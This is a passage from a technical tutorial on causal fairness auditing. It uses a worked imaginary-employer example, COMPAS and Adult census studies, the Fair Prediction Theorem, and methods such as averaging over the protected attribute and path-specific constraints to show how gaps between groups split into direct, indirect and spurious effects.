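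A bigger concern is the audit's diagram, which assumes that country does not affect bank or currency. The dataset has no country column, so Multerer and colleagues inferred each account's country from the name of its bank or, where the name gave no clue, from the currency the bank's customers sent most often. The classifiers use both bank and currency as inputs. When the auditors change a sender's country to the United States, the bank and currency stay the same, so the classifiers can still use them as proxies for the original country. The direct effects may therefore understate how much the classifiers depend on country. Multerer and colleagues acknowledge that country probably affects other inputs. They also measure only effects of changing country, so the audit does not estimate the part of any gap that comes from backdoor paths.

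### An automated audit

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does much of this work without an expert. It uses the Standard Fairness Model, computes the effects from the data, and has a language model write up the results. The paper includes two demonstrations on the Adult census data, with sex as A and low income as the outcome.

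| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders, Z | Education | Household relationship, native country |
| Mediators, M | Hours worked | Hours worked, occupation |
| Gap between women and men | About 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Direct effect | About 16 points | −0.5 points |
| Spurious effect | Less than 3 points | 16.8 points (97%) |

The gap depends only on sex and income, so the two runs must have prepared the data slightly differently. More importantly, most of the gap in the first run is a direct effect of sex, whereas in the second, household relationship accounts for nearly all of it. Berarducci and colleagues therefore conclude from the second run that there is no substantial discrimination.

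The second conclusion depends on treating the relationship column as a confounder. The column has values such as "husband" and "wife", which sex largely determines, so it belongs among the mediators. Moving it there would probably turn most of the 16.8 spurious points into an indirect effect. The data also contain almost no women recorded as husbands, so the formula has almost no one to compare with the men in that category. Education is a doubtful confounder too, since sex may have affected how long people stayed in school. A tool for non-experts should at least prompt users to check whether the protected attribute could have affected each confounder, because readers won't be able to spot the mistake in a well-written report.

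### Tests that need no diagram

Some auditors avoid these choices by testing only for leakage, meaning that the inputs carry information about A into the prediction. Three such tests apply to the imaginary employer, whose score is Ŷ = 0.5M + Z. Comparing it with a second imaginary employer shows what the tests can and cannot establish. The second employer uses the same formula in a place where region is irrelevant and selective schools prefer members of the religion, admitting 70% of them and 30% of non-members.

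The two employers' records of religion, schooling, references and scores have the same distribution, and both have a gap of 1.6 points. For the first employer, 1.0 point of the gap is frontdoor and 0.6 is backdoor. For the second, all 1.6 points are frontdoor, because religion affects schooling there. Any test that uses only these records must give both employers the same result.

**Comparing coefficients.** The auditor fits a regression of the outcome on the inputs, adds A, fits it again on the same people, and compares each input's coefficient. Suppose managers once rated recruits with Y = 0.5Z + A + noise, favouring members by a full point. Members are 70% of the people from selective schools and 30% of the others, so the slope of A on Z is 0.4. The coefficient on schooling is

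without A: 0.5 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.9

with A: 0.5

The drop means that 0.4 of schooling's weight came from its association with religion. Bootstrapping the difference shows whether it could be due to chance.

Colorado's insurance regulator included this comparison in a 2023 draft rule for life insurers. Under the draft, an insurer first compares approval rates and prices between racial groups. If approval rates differ by at least 5 percentage points, or prices by at least 5%, the insurer then tests whether race accounts for the predictive power of its outside data sources.

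The test can miss a gap between the groups. If managers had rated recruits fairly, with Y = 0.9Z + noise, the coefficient on schooling would be 0.9 in both regressions. A model trained on schooling alone would be 0.9Z under either the actual or the fair ratings, with the same gap of 0.36 between the groups, but it would fail the test under the actual ratings and pass under the fair ones. Adding A can also raise a coefficient, as it does for the music degree, from 0.5 to 1. An auditor should look for rises as well as drops, because both are signs of leakage.

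The auditor trains a classifier to predict the protected attribute A from the inputs and measures its AUC on people who were not in the training data, as Ceccon and colleagues did with standard datasets. For the employer, schooling alone gives an AUC of 0.70. Schooling and references together give 0.94 if the noise in the references has a standard deviation of 1.

That figure describes the inputs, and a predictor may ignore much of what they reveal, so it helps to repeat the test with the score as the only input. This gives an AUC of 0.90 here, so the employer's score reveals most of what the inputs do about an applicant's religion. Even a modest AUC can accompany a large gap between groups. In the COMPAS data, the AUC for race was only 0.694, yet the gap in the rate of high scores between Black defendants and others is about 25 percentage points.

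**Measuring capacity.** The auditor can also calculate the largest gap that any decision based on the inputs could produce. The best way to maximise the gap is to accept everyone whose inputs make them more likely to be members than non-members. With equal-sized groups, the largest gap is

capacity = 2 × (accuracy of the best guess of A) − 1

Schooling alone identifies an applicant's group 70% of the time, so its capacity is 0.4. References and schooling together identify it 86% of the time, so their capacity is 0.72. If the employer interviews the top-scoring half of applicants, it interviews 79% of members and 21% of non-members. This gap of 58 points is 80% of the 72-point maximum that the inputs allow.

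Capacity is useful before anyone has built a model, because it sets an upper limit on the harm any model could do with the same inputs. If it is close to zero, neither frontdoor nor backdoor paths can produce much of a gap in decisions. Estimates of capacity from data are usually too low, because a trained classifier may guess the protected attribute less accurately than the best possible classifier would.

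All of these numbers are the same for both employers. The tests show that schooling reveals religion, but not whether this is because religion affects schooling or because region affects both. The region column would settle this, while more applicants or a better classifier would not. For the first employer, members and non-members from the same region attend selective schools at the same rate, 75% in one region and 25% in the other. For the second, the rates are 70% for members and 30% for non-members in every region. The auditor could therefore distinguish the two employers by asking a few hundred applicants where they grew up. In practice, there may be other shared causes that the auditor has not thought to ask about.

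### When nobody recorded the attribute

All three tests need records of A, which many organisations do not have. Without them, an auditor who can run the employer's score can edit its inputs directly. For example, the auditor can raise an applicant's references by two points and see the score rise by one. This measures exactly how much references affect the score, but not how much religion affects references, so it covers only half of the frontdoor path.

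Another option is to estimate each person's probability of belonging to a group from facts such as surname and address, using census data. The Colorado draft has insurers estimate race in this way. For the employer, suppose the auditor knows that 90% of applicants from one region are members and 10% from the other. The average score is 2.025 in the first region and 0.475 in the second, and the true gap between members and non-members is 1.6. Three common calculations give different answers:

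| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Treat everyone from the first region as a member and everyone else as a non-member | 1.55 |
| Count each person as part member and part non-member, in proportion to the probabilities | 1.24 |
| Regress the score on the probability of membership | 1.94 |

The second method underestimates the gap because members outscore non-members from the same region, and it splits that difference between the groups. The third overestimates the gap because people from the first region outscore people of the same religion from the second due to their schools, and it attributes that difference to religion. When both score differences run in these directions, the true gap lies between the two estimates. An auditor can check the directions only with a sample of people whose religion is known. The first method's estimate is close here only because its two errors happen to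 nearly cancel.

Splitting an estimated gap by path is riskier. The auditor who uses region as a proxy for religion and adjusts for schooling would attribute 0.80 points to the frontdoor path and 0.75 to the backdoor paths, instead of 1.0 and 0.6. Region creates the backdoor paths, so this proxy mixes the frontdoor and backdoor contributions. Using surnames and addresses as proxies for race may cause the same problem, because an address can affect a score for reasons other than race.

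If a public body holds the attribute, the auditor may not need individual records. Estimated shares for whole groups, like those in the Dutch student-grant audit, can be enough to detect a disparity, but they cannot show how two people in the same group were treated. Where the law allows it, the most reliable approach is probably to ask a random sample of people for the attribute, keep the answers from the decision-makers, and use them to estimate the disparity and check the probabilities. People who decline to answer may differ from those who agree, so the auditor should compare the two groups' scores before relying on the sample.

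## Checking predictors trained under a fairness constraint

A developer whose model shows a gap between groups can retrain it under a fairness constraint, a condition that the new predictions must satisfy. A common constraint requires the groups' average predictions to be equal. But the gap between the averages is a sum of contributions from several paths, and nonzero contributions can cancel out.

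### A gap of zero with two open paths

The imaginary employer scored applicants with 0.5M + Z, where M is the rating from references and Z is 1 for a selective school. Members of the religion averaged 1.6 points more than non-members. Suppose the employer now wants equal averages without using religion as an input. It keeps the weight on references and lowers the weight on schooling, w, until the gap closes. Members lead by 2.4 in references and by 0.4 in schooling, so the employer needs

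0.5 × 2.4 + w × 0.4 = 0

which gives w = −3. Both groups then average −0.75. Membership still adds 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 point along the frontdoor path, A → M → Ŷ. The difference in schooling now contributes 0.4 × (0.5 − 3) = −1.0 along the backdoor paths.

| Applicants | Average of 0.5M + Z | Average of 0.5M − 3Z |
|---|---|---|
| Members, selective school | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Members, ordinary school | 1.0 | 1.0 |
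| Non-members, selective school | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Non-members, ordinary school | 0 | 0 |

Among people from ordinary schools, members rise from third to first and non-members from last to second. Both groups from selective schools fall two places, leaving selective-school non-members last. Members still score one point more than non-members with the same schooling. The average scores of members and non-members match only because the new score penalises selective schooling, which is more common among members.

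Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) use the term "induced discrimination" for a change in the influence of inputs associated with a protected attribute. Here the weight on schooling went from 1 to −3. They found that leading fair-learning methods can discriminate through associated inputs in this way, or in the reverse direction.

Cancellation can also arise without a fairness constraint. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that hires accountants based on a test. Women do better than men of the same age, and older candidates do better than younger ones, but female applicants are younger on average because women tend to leave the profession earlier. Men and women have the same distribution of test results and the same chance of a job. Being a woman raises that chance by about 14 percentage points through the test, and the age difference lowers it by the same amount.

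Suppose a regulator requires candidates with similar test results to have similar chances of being hired. The start-up passes this test and a test of equal averages. Plečko and Bareinboim think the cancellation might be acceptable if women leave for other careers by choice, but could be unfair if something drives them out. The hiring records look the same in both cases.

### The Fair Prediction Theorem

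Plečko and Bareinboim prove that a zero gap almost never closes every path in a large class of simple models. Their Fair Prediction Theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The data follow the Standard Fairness Model, with any number of confounders Z and mediators M.
- A has two values, and every other equation is linear.
- The coefficients in those equations are random, each drawn uniformly from −1 to 1.
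- The predictor is the linear function of A, M and Z that has the smallest squared error among those with a zero gap.

The theorem states that the predictor's direct, indirect and spurious effects are then all zero with probability 0.

The proof is geometric. Plečko and Bareinboim treat the predictor's weights as a point in space. For the employer, a score with weights w_A, w_M and w_Z on religion, references and schooling has these effects:

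- Direct: w_A
- Indirect: 2 × w_M
- Spurious: 0.4 × (w_M + w_Z)

Requiring the effects to sum to zero confines the weights to a plane. Requiring each effect to be zero gives three planes that meet only where every weight is zero and everyone gets the same score. Predictors with equal squared error form an ellipsoid around the best unconstrained weights, and the best zero-gap predictor is where the smallest ellipsoid to reach the zero-sum plane touches it. Every effect would be zero at that point only by coincidence. With more mediators or confounders, every effect can be zero at more than one point, but the ellipsoid touches the plane at one of them only if the coefficients satisfy an exact polynomial equation. The solutions of such an equation take up no volume in the space of possible coefficients.

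The employer's case shows where the best predictor ends up. Suppose managers' past ratings were Y = 0.5M + Z + noise, and the model may use religion and a constant term. The constraint requires a change of 1.6 points in the difference between the groups. Any variation in the change within a group adds error without helping to close the gap, so the cheapest change is the same for everyone in a group. With groups of equal size, training takes 0.8 from every member and gives 0.8 to every non-member:

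Ŷ = 0.5M + Z − 1.6A + 0.8

The indirect effect is still 1.0 and the spurious effect 0.6. Training has added a direct effect of −1.6, although the managers never considered religion. The same argument applies to any model with access to A that minimises squared error, whether or not it is linear.

If a model has no access to A, a linear score it builds from references (M) and schooling (Z) has a zero gap only when the score is a multiple of M − 6Z. If the noise in the references has a standard deviation of 1, the multiple that best predicts the managers' ratings is about −0.17M + 1.03Z, which gives people lower scores for better references.

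"Almost never" here means with probability 0 when a model's coefficients are drawn at random. Models in which a zero gap closes every path do exist, but the probability of drawing one is 0, as it is for drawing exactly zero from the numbers between −1 and 1. Real coefficients are not drawn at random, and some may be exactly zero. If A does not affect any mediator and is unrelated to every confounder, only the direct path is left, so closing the gap closes the path. An auditor can therefore rely on a zero gap if there are good reasons to think that only one of the three kinds of path exists.

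The theorem also does not establish how large the remaining effects are. By its second part, there is some distance from zero within which all three effects fall in at most a quarter of the models. Such a distance must exist once the exact case has probability 0, but it could be tiny. It depends on the number of variables, and the proof gives no usable value for it. Experiments are needed to find out whether the effects matter in practice.

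### Three constrained models on the COMPAS data

Plečko and Bareinboim ran such an experiment on the Broward County reoffending data, with white and non-white defendants as the groups. They trained four predictors:

- **Unconstrained:** a random forest, which averages many decision trees.
- **Reweighing:** a logistic regression on training data in which some people count for more than others, with weights that make race and reoffending independent.
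- **Reductions:** a logistic regression trained repeatedly, with penalties that push the gap towards zero.
- **Reject-option:** the random forest again, with a separate cut-off for each group. The cut-offs are as close to 0.5 as possible while making the rates of high-risk predictions equal.

All three constrained models had a much smaller gap than the unconstrained one, but none removed the direct, indirect and spurious effects. This fits the theorem, although none of the three methods meets its assumptions exactly. The reject-option method, for example, uses separate cut-offs for two groups, which has the same effect as adding points to one group's scores and so creates a direct path from race to the decision.

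The experiment uses only one dataset, and the reweighing and reductions models differ from the unconstrained forest in model type as well as in constraint. It shows that effects remain, but not how much of each effect the constraint caused.

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* also tests a fifth kind of predictor on the same data. It was trained to remove the direct and indirect effects of race but leave the spurious effect through age and sex, which a hypothetical court had accepted. The direct effect was −0.7 ± 1.1 percentage points, the indirect effect 0.3 ± 2.0 and the spurious effect 2.8 ± 1.2. The total gap is 2.3 points, so this predictor would rank below one with a gap of zero if only the total were checked, even though it meets the court's requirements on each path.

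A stricter constraint can fail too. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company gives job candidates a test on which half of the men and half of the women do well. It offers jobs to half of all candidates regardless of their result, and also to every man who does well and every woman who does badly, so 75% of each sex receive an offer. To remove any remaining bias, the company edits the women's records as little as possible until each combination of test result and offer is as common among women as among men.

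Sex is now independent of everything else in the records, but the edit has created an indirect effect. Changing a candidate from male to female along the path through the test now lowers the chance of an offer by 12.5 percentage points. This happens because the company used each woman's offer to decide her new test result, so the result now partly depends on the unrecorded chance factors that affected the offer. An auditor who applied the usual formulas to the edited records would find no indirect effect, because the formulas assume that a mediator and the outcome share no unrecorded cause.

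### Counterfactually fair models with a gap

A model can also have a gap without treating anyone differently because of their group. The employer's score based on schooling alone, Ŷ = Z, is an example, and the table compares it with three scores that have no gap.

| Score | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap | Change in a person's score if they became a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5M − 3Z | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
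| 0.5M + Z − 1.6A | −1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5M − A − 0.5Z | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last score equals half the noise in an applicant's references. It satisfies both definitions, although its direct and indirect effects are not zero and it would fail under the Fair Prediction Theorem. The two effects cancel within each person, so nobody's score depends on their religion. The same kind of correction made predictions fair for the music students whose first test was biased. In the first row, an effect on individuals cancels against a difference between the people in the two groups, but every applicant's score still depends on their religion.

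### Whether counterfactual fairness amounts to statistical parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are nearly the same. They use the stronger form of parity, which requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same in each group. If they are right, developers could skip the causal diagram and equalise predictions across groups.

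The first claim is that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity. For two groups a and a′, the proof amounts to a chain of equalities:

P(Ŷ = y | a) = P(Ŷ(a) = y | a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | a′) = P(Ŷ = y | a′)

The first and last steps hold because setting A to the value it already has changes nothing. The second step is counterfactual fairness, averaged over everyone in group a. The third step requires that the two groups would have the same distribution of predictions if everyone had the same value of A. That holds if A is independent of the background factors. This independence rules out open backdoor paths.

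Rosenblatt and Witter assume this independence, arguing that every causal model they know of leaves out arrows into A and that a person's underlying merit should not depend on race or gender. Bhadane and colleagues prove the same result for the Berkeley admissions model when it has no hidden common causes, and point out that a test for parity is then also a test for counterfactual fairness.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, agrees with the result for diagrams of this kind but not in general, because it fails if A shares a cause with one of the inputs. In the case of the employer's schooling score, if everyone had the same religion, 70% of the people who are now members would still have attended a selective school, compared with 30% of the others. The third step of the proof therefore fails, and the gap of 0.4 remains. A gap is evidence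 of counterfactual unfairness only if the auditor can rule out such shared causes, which is difficult for attributes such as race and religion.

The second claim is that a trivial change can make any predictor that satisfies parity counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter treat the original prediction as the person's background factor, U. The new predictor outputs U, which by definition does not depend on A.

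Suppose the employer replaces each score, 0.5M + Z, with the applicant's percentile among people of the same religion. The percentiles then have the same distribution in both groups. If the noise in the references has a standard deviation of 1, a non-member from a selective school with typical references is at the 85th percentile. If she were a member, she would have better references, but she would be ranked against a group in which selective schooling is common, and she would be at the 65th percentile. Her references and rank would change in this way even if her percentile were called a background factor.

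Silva describes this mistake as confusing a mathematical construct with a real cause. Rosenblatt and Witter defend their theorem by saying that it starts from a predictor alone and lets the analyst choose the causal model. Read that way, the theorem is correct, but it shows only that the predictor is fair in some causal model. An auditor needs to know whether the predictor is fair in the model that describes the applicants.

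Silva also shows that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness even if A has no shared causes. Suppose schooling plays no part, so that M = 2A + noise. The score M − 2A then has the same distribution in both groups. Take a non-member whose references are rated 1. If membership would not change her noise, her rating as a member would be 3 and her score would still be 1. But membership might change her noise, because other employers might have written her references. If the noise in the two cases has a correlation of ρ, her score as a member would average ρ instead of 1, so the score is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1. Nobody can measure ρ, even in a trial that assigned religion at random, because each person has only one set of references.

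Rosenblatt and Witter also ran an experiment on the law-school data. Two simple methods for achieving parity beat three versions of Kusner and colleagues' algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva objects that one of the three was fairness through unawareness. That is close to the opposite of what Kusner and colleagues had proposed, which was to use only inputs that the attribute does not affect. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about counterfactually fair methods.

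The disagreement comes down to what the analyst is willing to assume:

| Does A share an unblocked cause with the inputs? | Does counterfactual fairness guarantee parity? | Does parity guarantee counterfactual fairness? |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Only with assumptions about individuals that nobody can test |
| Yes | No | No |

### Cut-offs

Many predictors produce a score that someone turns into a yes-or-no decision with a cut-off. Constraining the average score doesn't guarantee that the decisions meet the same constraint. Suppose past employers always give non-members a reference rating of 5 out of 10, but give members 4 or 6 with equal probability, and the score is the rating. Both groups average 5, and religion has an average effect of zero along A → M → Ŷ. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 6, it interviews half of the members and none of the non-members. If it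 lowers the cut-off to 5, it interviews half of the members and all of the non-members. Religion affects the spread of the scores along this path but not their average, so applying a cut-off produces a gap in interview rates.

The zero-gap score 0.5M − 3Z behaves in a similar way. With noise in the references that has a standard deviation of 1, moving the cut-off by one point reverses which group does better:

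| Cut-off | Members interviewed | Non-members interviewed | Gap, in points | Frontdoor part | Backdoor part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 32% | 59% | −27 | +12 | −39 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 11% | +14 | +48 | −34 |

Plecko and Bareinboim measure how much a cut-off adds to the gap between groups by subtracting each person's score from the decision, counted as 1 or 0. Suppose a company used to hire 51% of men and 49% of women, and now hires everyone whose predicted chance of being hired is at least half. Each man scores 0.51 and is hired, a difference of 0.49. Each woman scores 0.49 and is rejected, a difference of −0.49. The gap in decisions is 100 percentage points, of which 2 come from the score and 98 from the cut-off.

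The same split provably works for the direct, indirect and spurious effects separately. The effect on the decision along each path is the effect on the score plus the effect on the difference between decision and score. If the score is the best possible under squared error and the data follow the Standard Fairness Model, the effects on the score also equal those on the true outcome. An auditor can then separate the part of each effect already present in the true outcome from the part that the cut-off adds.

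A cut-off can also reduce the gap between groups. If one group's scores are all 0.95 and another's are all 0.6, a cut-off of 0.5 accepts everyone in both groups.

A person's counterfactually fair score would be exactly the same had their protected attribute been different, so any decision that applies one cut-off to everyone would be the same too. This doesn't hold if groups have different cut-offs.

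### A checklist for a constrained model

1. Use the final output. If people receive a decision, test the decision, with the cut-offs actually in use. Also test slightly higher and lower cut-offs, since a small move can reverse the gap.
2. Use the records as collected. If the developer edited or reweighted the training data, do not estimate effects from the edited version.
3. Compute the total gap and the direct, indirect and spurious effects, with an interval for each. Start from each group in turn, because the split can differ.
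4. Add up the sizes of the three effects, ignoring their signs, and compare the total with the gap. For 0.5M − 3Z, the sizes add up to 2.0 and the gap is 0. A sum much larger than the gap signals cancellation.
5. Compare the groups among people with the same confounders. Members from each kind of school score one point higher than non-members from the same kind of school, even though the overall averages are equal.
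6. Compute the same effects for the true outcome and for an unconstrained version of the model. Forbidden effects should be close to zero, and accepted ones should be close to those on the outcome.
7. Compare the weights with those of the unconstrained model. Look for a weight that has changed sign, such as schooling's change from 1 to −3, or a new term for the protected attribute.
8. Estimate how each person's output would change if their attribute were different. This separates a correction within each person from a cancellation between different people.

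| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Gap and all three effects near zero | The constraint closed the paths, at least on average |
| Gap near zero, direct and indirect effects opposite, individual outputs unchanged | The model corrects a biased input, but uses A to do so |
| Gap near zero, spurious effect opposite to the others | Cancellation between groups of different people |
| A direct effect that the unconstrained model lacked | Points or cut-offs that depend on the group |
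| A gap, but only a spurious effect | Possibly counterfactually fair, so the question is whether to permit the backdoor paths |
| Effects near zero for the score but not for the decision | The cut-off has restored a path's influence |

An effect whose interval runs from −5 to 5 points has not passed any of these tests, and the auditor should report it as unresolved.

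## Building a predictor that closes the chosen paths

Methods for training a score without the forbidden paths differ mainly in how much the developer must assume about how the protected attribute, A, affects the other variables. Averaging predictions over A requires no causal diagram, while correcting one input for one path requires an equation for every affected variable along that path. Stronger assumptions let a method keep more information about each job applicant, but they also create more ways for it to fail.

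To compare the methods, suppose the imaginary employer trains its score on managers' past ratings:

Y = 0.5M + Z + noise

As before, Z is 1 for a selective school, and M = 2A + Z + noise is the rating from references, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The original score, 0.5M + Z, is the most accurate predictor of these ratings. Of its 1.6-point gap between members and non-members, 1.0 comes from the frontdoor path through references and 0.6 from the backdoor paths from region.

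### Averaging over the attribute

Mathias Lindholm and colleagues proposed the least demanding method in 2022, for insurance prices:

1. Train a model on all the inputs, including A.
2. For each new person, compute the prediction under every value of A, leaving their other inputs unchanged.
3. Average these predictions, weighting each value of A by its share of the population.

Ŷ = Σₐ f(a, m, z) × P(a)

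Training a model with A keeps it from using the other inputs as proxies for A, and averaging its predictions over A then gives everyone the same contribution from A. This works well for the biased CV reviewers, whose marks led a model without gender to penalise statistics graduates. A model with gender gives men 6 and women 4 whatever their degree. If half the applicants are men, averaging gives everyone 5, the mark they all deserved.

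The method does badly on the music degree. There the first test result is X = A + T, where A is +1 for men and −1 for women, and the final result is aptitude, T. The model with A predicts X − A, which is exactly right. Averaging over equal numbers of men and women gives

½(X − 1) + ½(X + 1) = X

The average prediction is now 1 for men and −1 for women, a gap of 2. The model that omits A predicts X/2, which has a gap of 1. Its mean squared error is 0.5, and averaging raises this to 1. Averaging does worse on both measures because it replaces the term −A, which corrected the examiners' bias, with a constant. It also keeps the full weight on X, which the model without A halves.

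Averaging therefore removes the direct path A → Ŷ and prevents the predictor from using other inputs as substitutes for A. It leaves open every path through a variable that A affects, and every backdoor path. The employer's managers never considered religion, so a model trained on their ratings gives A no weight, and averaging leaves the score and its gap of 1.6 unchanged.

Averaging can also shift the overall level of the predictions. If managers had given one point to members from selective schools and nothing to anyone else, the average rating would be 0.35, but the averaged score would be 0.5Z, with a mean of 0.25. An insurer whose predictions were too low in this way would collect too little to cover its claims. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) also cites research on how customers' responses and price optimisation can undo the fairness of an insurer's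 cost model before anyone pays a premium.

### Using only variables that the attribute does not affect

A developer who knows which variables A affects can drop them and train on the rest. Kusner and colleagues call this the first of three levels of assumptions because it requires only a partial causal order, with no equations. Dropping these variables closes every frontdoor path but leaves the backdoor paths open.

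The employer would drop references and keep schooling. Training on schooling alone gives

Ŷ = 0.3 + 1.9Z

with a gap of 0.76. Selective schooling is really worth 1.5 points in the managers' ratings, 1 directly and 0.5 through references. The other 0.4 appears because people from selective schools are more often members, and members get better references. The score is counterfactually fair, but it still rewards schooling partly as a sign of religion. The employer can fix this by combining the two methods. Training on A and Z together and then averaging over A gives 0.5 + 1.5Z, with a gap of 0.6.

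This approach also discards what the references show about an individual, and sometimes it leaves nothing to train on. In the law-school study, Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affected both earlier grades and entrance-exam scores, so the approach left them with no recorded inputs.

### Repairing the training data

Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, change the data instead of the model, and do not need a diagram. The user sorts the columns into four groups: protected attributes, inadmissible variables, admissible variables (which may influence the decision even if A affects them), and others unrelated to A. The method then has three steps:

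1. Estimate how all the columns except the outcome are distributed together. With many columns this is too large a table to estimate directly, so the method breaks it into small overlapping groups of strongly related columns.
2. Estimate how the outcome depends on the admissible and unrelated columns only.
3. Edit the records until they match the combination of the two estimates.

For example, in a hiring dataset where employers prefer men regardless of strength, the repair corrects the hiring decisions without changing the data to show every man as strong and every woman as weak. Zheng and colleagues say some earlier repair methods distort the data in this way. In any classifier that closely follows the repaired data, A should then influence predictions only through admissible variables.

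Sorting the columns requires some of the same judgements as drawing a diagram. If the employer marks references as admissible, the repair changes nothing, so the gap stays at 1.6. If it marks them as inadmissible, step 2 estimates the ratings from schooling alone, which gives 0.3 + 1.9Z again. The definition of fairness covers only the effects of intervening on A, so it does not cover backdoor paths.

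### Constraining the effects during training

With a full diagram, a developer can calculate the effect of A along the forbidden paths and limit it while the model is learning. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser proposed this in 2018. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, describe the procedure:

1. Write the forbidden effect as a formula in the model's coefficients.
2. Fit the model to the data while keeping that effect within a narrow range around no effect.
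3. For a new person, average over the variables that A affects through forbidden paths instead of using the person's own values, because those values still contain the forbidden effect.

The third step reduces accuracy considerably. On the Adult census data, Nabi and Shpitser removed the direct effect of sex on income and its effect through marital status. In their diagram, marital status affects education, occupation and working hours, so the model had to average over all of these and could use only sex, age and nationality. It was 72% accurate, compared with 82% without the constraint.

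A single limit on several forbidden paths also lets their effects cancel out. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, avoid this by setting separate targets for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. As in their COMPAS analysis, the target is zero for a forbidden effect and the size of the corresponding effect on the true outcome for a permitted one. They train a neural network to minimise its prediction error plus λ times the squared distance of each effect from its target. They then search for the smallest λ at which no effect differs significantly from its target in tests on held-out data.

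This method can close backdoor paths as well as frontdoor ones. It assumes no hidden common causes beyond the one linking A and the confounders, although bounds on the effects can relax this assumption. The tests are easier to pass when the held-out sample is small, so a developer should report the interval for each effect as well as whether the model passed. Because the targets are group averages, individual scores may still depend on A.

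### Tuning derivatives

Edström and colleagues address the problem that training without A shifts A's influence onto correlated inputs. In their simulation with Y = −A + Z + M + noise, penalising the direct path alone pushed the weights on Z and M below their true value of 1. They therefore require a fair predictor's rate of change to be zero along forbidden paths and to match that of the true outcome along permitted paths.

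They prove that such a predictor exists, when the forbidden path is the direct one, only if A and the permitted input do not interact:

∂²E[Y | a, m, z] / ∂a ∂m = 0

Suppose managers had valued each reference point at 0.5 for non-members and 0.75 for members. A score that ignores religion has to give references one weight, which cannot match both. If managers had instead used 0.5 for everyone and added a point to each member's score, the employer could drop the added point and keep the 0.5 weight.

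In the tuning method, the developer first trains an ordinary network with A as an input, then retrains a copy to reproduce the first network's predictions. The retraining adds one penalty on forbidden rates of change and another on any change in the permitted ones. Edström and colleagues tried this on the Broward County reoffending data, treating race, sex and age as protected attributes and the paths through prior offences and degree of charge as permitted.

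| Network | Accuracy | Direct effects remaining | Distortion of permitted paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Both penalties, equal weights | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Both penalties, lower weight on permitted paths | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Penalty on direct paths only | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Protected attributes fixed at typical values | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The last row is a stand-in for Lindholm's averaging. The accuracy intervals of the four constrained networks overlap, and the networks differ most clearly in the permitted paths. Distortion here means distance from the unconstrained network, whose rates are only estimates of the true rates.

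Derivatives suit continuous attributes such as age better than categories. In the network with equal penalties, the rate of change for sex was only 0.01, but switching a person's recorded sex changed the log-odds by 0.11 on average. The method deals only with directed paths, so backdoor paths stay open. To close an indirect path, the developer must replace the mediator with a version predicted without A, then use that version in the final model.

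### Inferring what the attribute did not cause

Instead of dropping the references, the employer could keep the part of them that religion did not cause. Kusner and colleagues recommend this when the developer can write an equation for each affected input:

1. Fit each input that A affects to its causes, including A.
2. Subtract A's contribution from each person's value.
3. Train the predictor on the corrected inputs and on any variables that A does not affect.
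4. Make the same subtraction for each new person, which requires knowing their A.

A regression of references on religion and schooling recovers M = 2A + Z, so the corrected reference is M − 2A. Training on the corrected reference and schooling alone would give 0.5(M − 2A) + 1.4Z + 0.3, with a gap of 0.76, because schooling would again stand in for religion. The employer can avoid this by including A as a further input in training and then averaging over that input, which gives

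Ŷ = 0.5(M − 2A) + Z + 0.5

Becoming a member would raise an applicant's references by 2, and the correction would subtract that 2, so the score would stay the same. The frontdoor path no longer contributes to the gap, and the remaining 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 comes entirely from the backdoor paths.

The regression must include schooling, or the correction would subtract too much from members, as it did when the employer had lost its schooling records. In the law-school study, Kusner and colleagues regressed grades and exam scores on race and sex alone. This gives the right correction only if nothing else that affects the grades or scores is associated with race or sex.

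To remove the remaining 0.6 as well, the employer could subtract 1.6A from the original score. Consider a member and a non-member who both attended a selective school and have a reference rating of 2. The original score gives each of them 2.0, and the new one gives the member 0.4 and the non-member 2.0. Of this 1.6 difference, 1.0 comes from the correction for references, which is justified because membership had added 2 points to the member's rating. The other 0.6 has no such justification. It lowers every member's score because of the group's higher rate of selective schooling, including the scores of members who went to ordinary schools. It also makes the score counterfactually unfair, because each applicant would score 0.6 lower as a member than as a non-member.

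Subtraction works when A shifts an input by a fixed amount. For other cases, Kusner and colleagues suggest assuming a hidden cause, such as a student's knowledge, that affects the inputs and is independent of A. A simulation draws many values of the hidden cause that are consistent with each student's record, race and sex. The predictor trains on these values, and for a new student it averages its predictions over such draws. In the law-school study, this method was slightly less accurate than using residuals, though it made weaker assumptions.

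Neither version can be fully tested. Kusner and colleagues point out that even experiments on every variable would leave infinitely many sets of equations consistent with the results. When experts disagree about the equations, a developer can train a predictor to be approximately fair under all the proposed models.

### Correcting only the forbidden part

The previous method removes A's entire effect on an input. Chiappa and Gillam remove only the part transmitted along forbidden paths, which suits inputs that A affects both fairly and unfairly.

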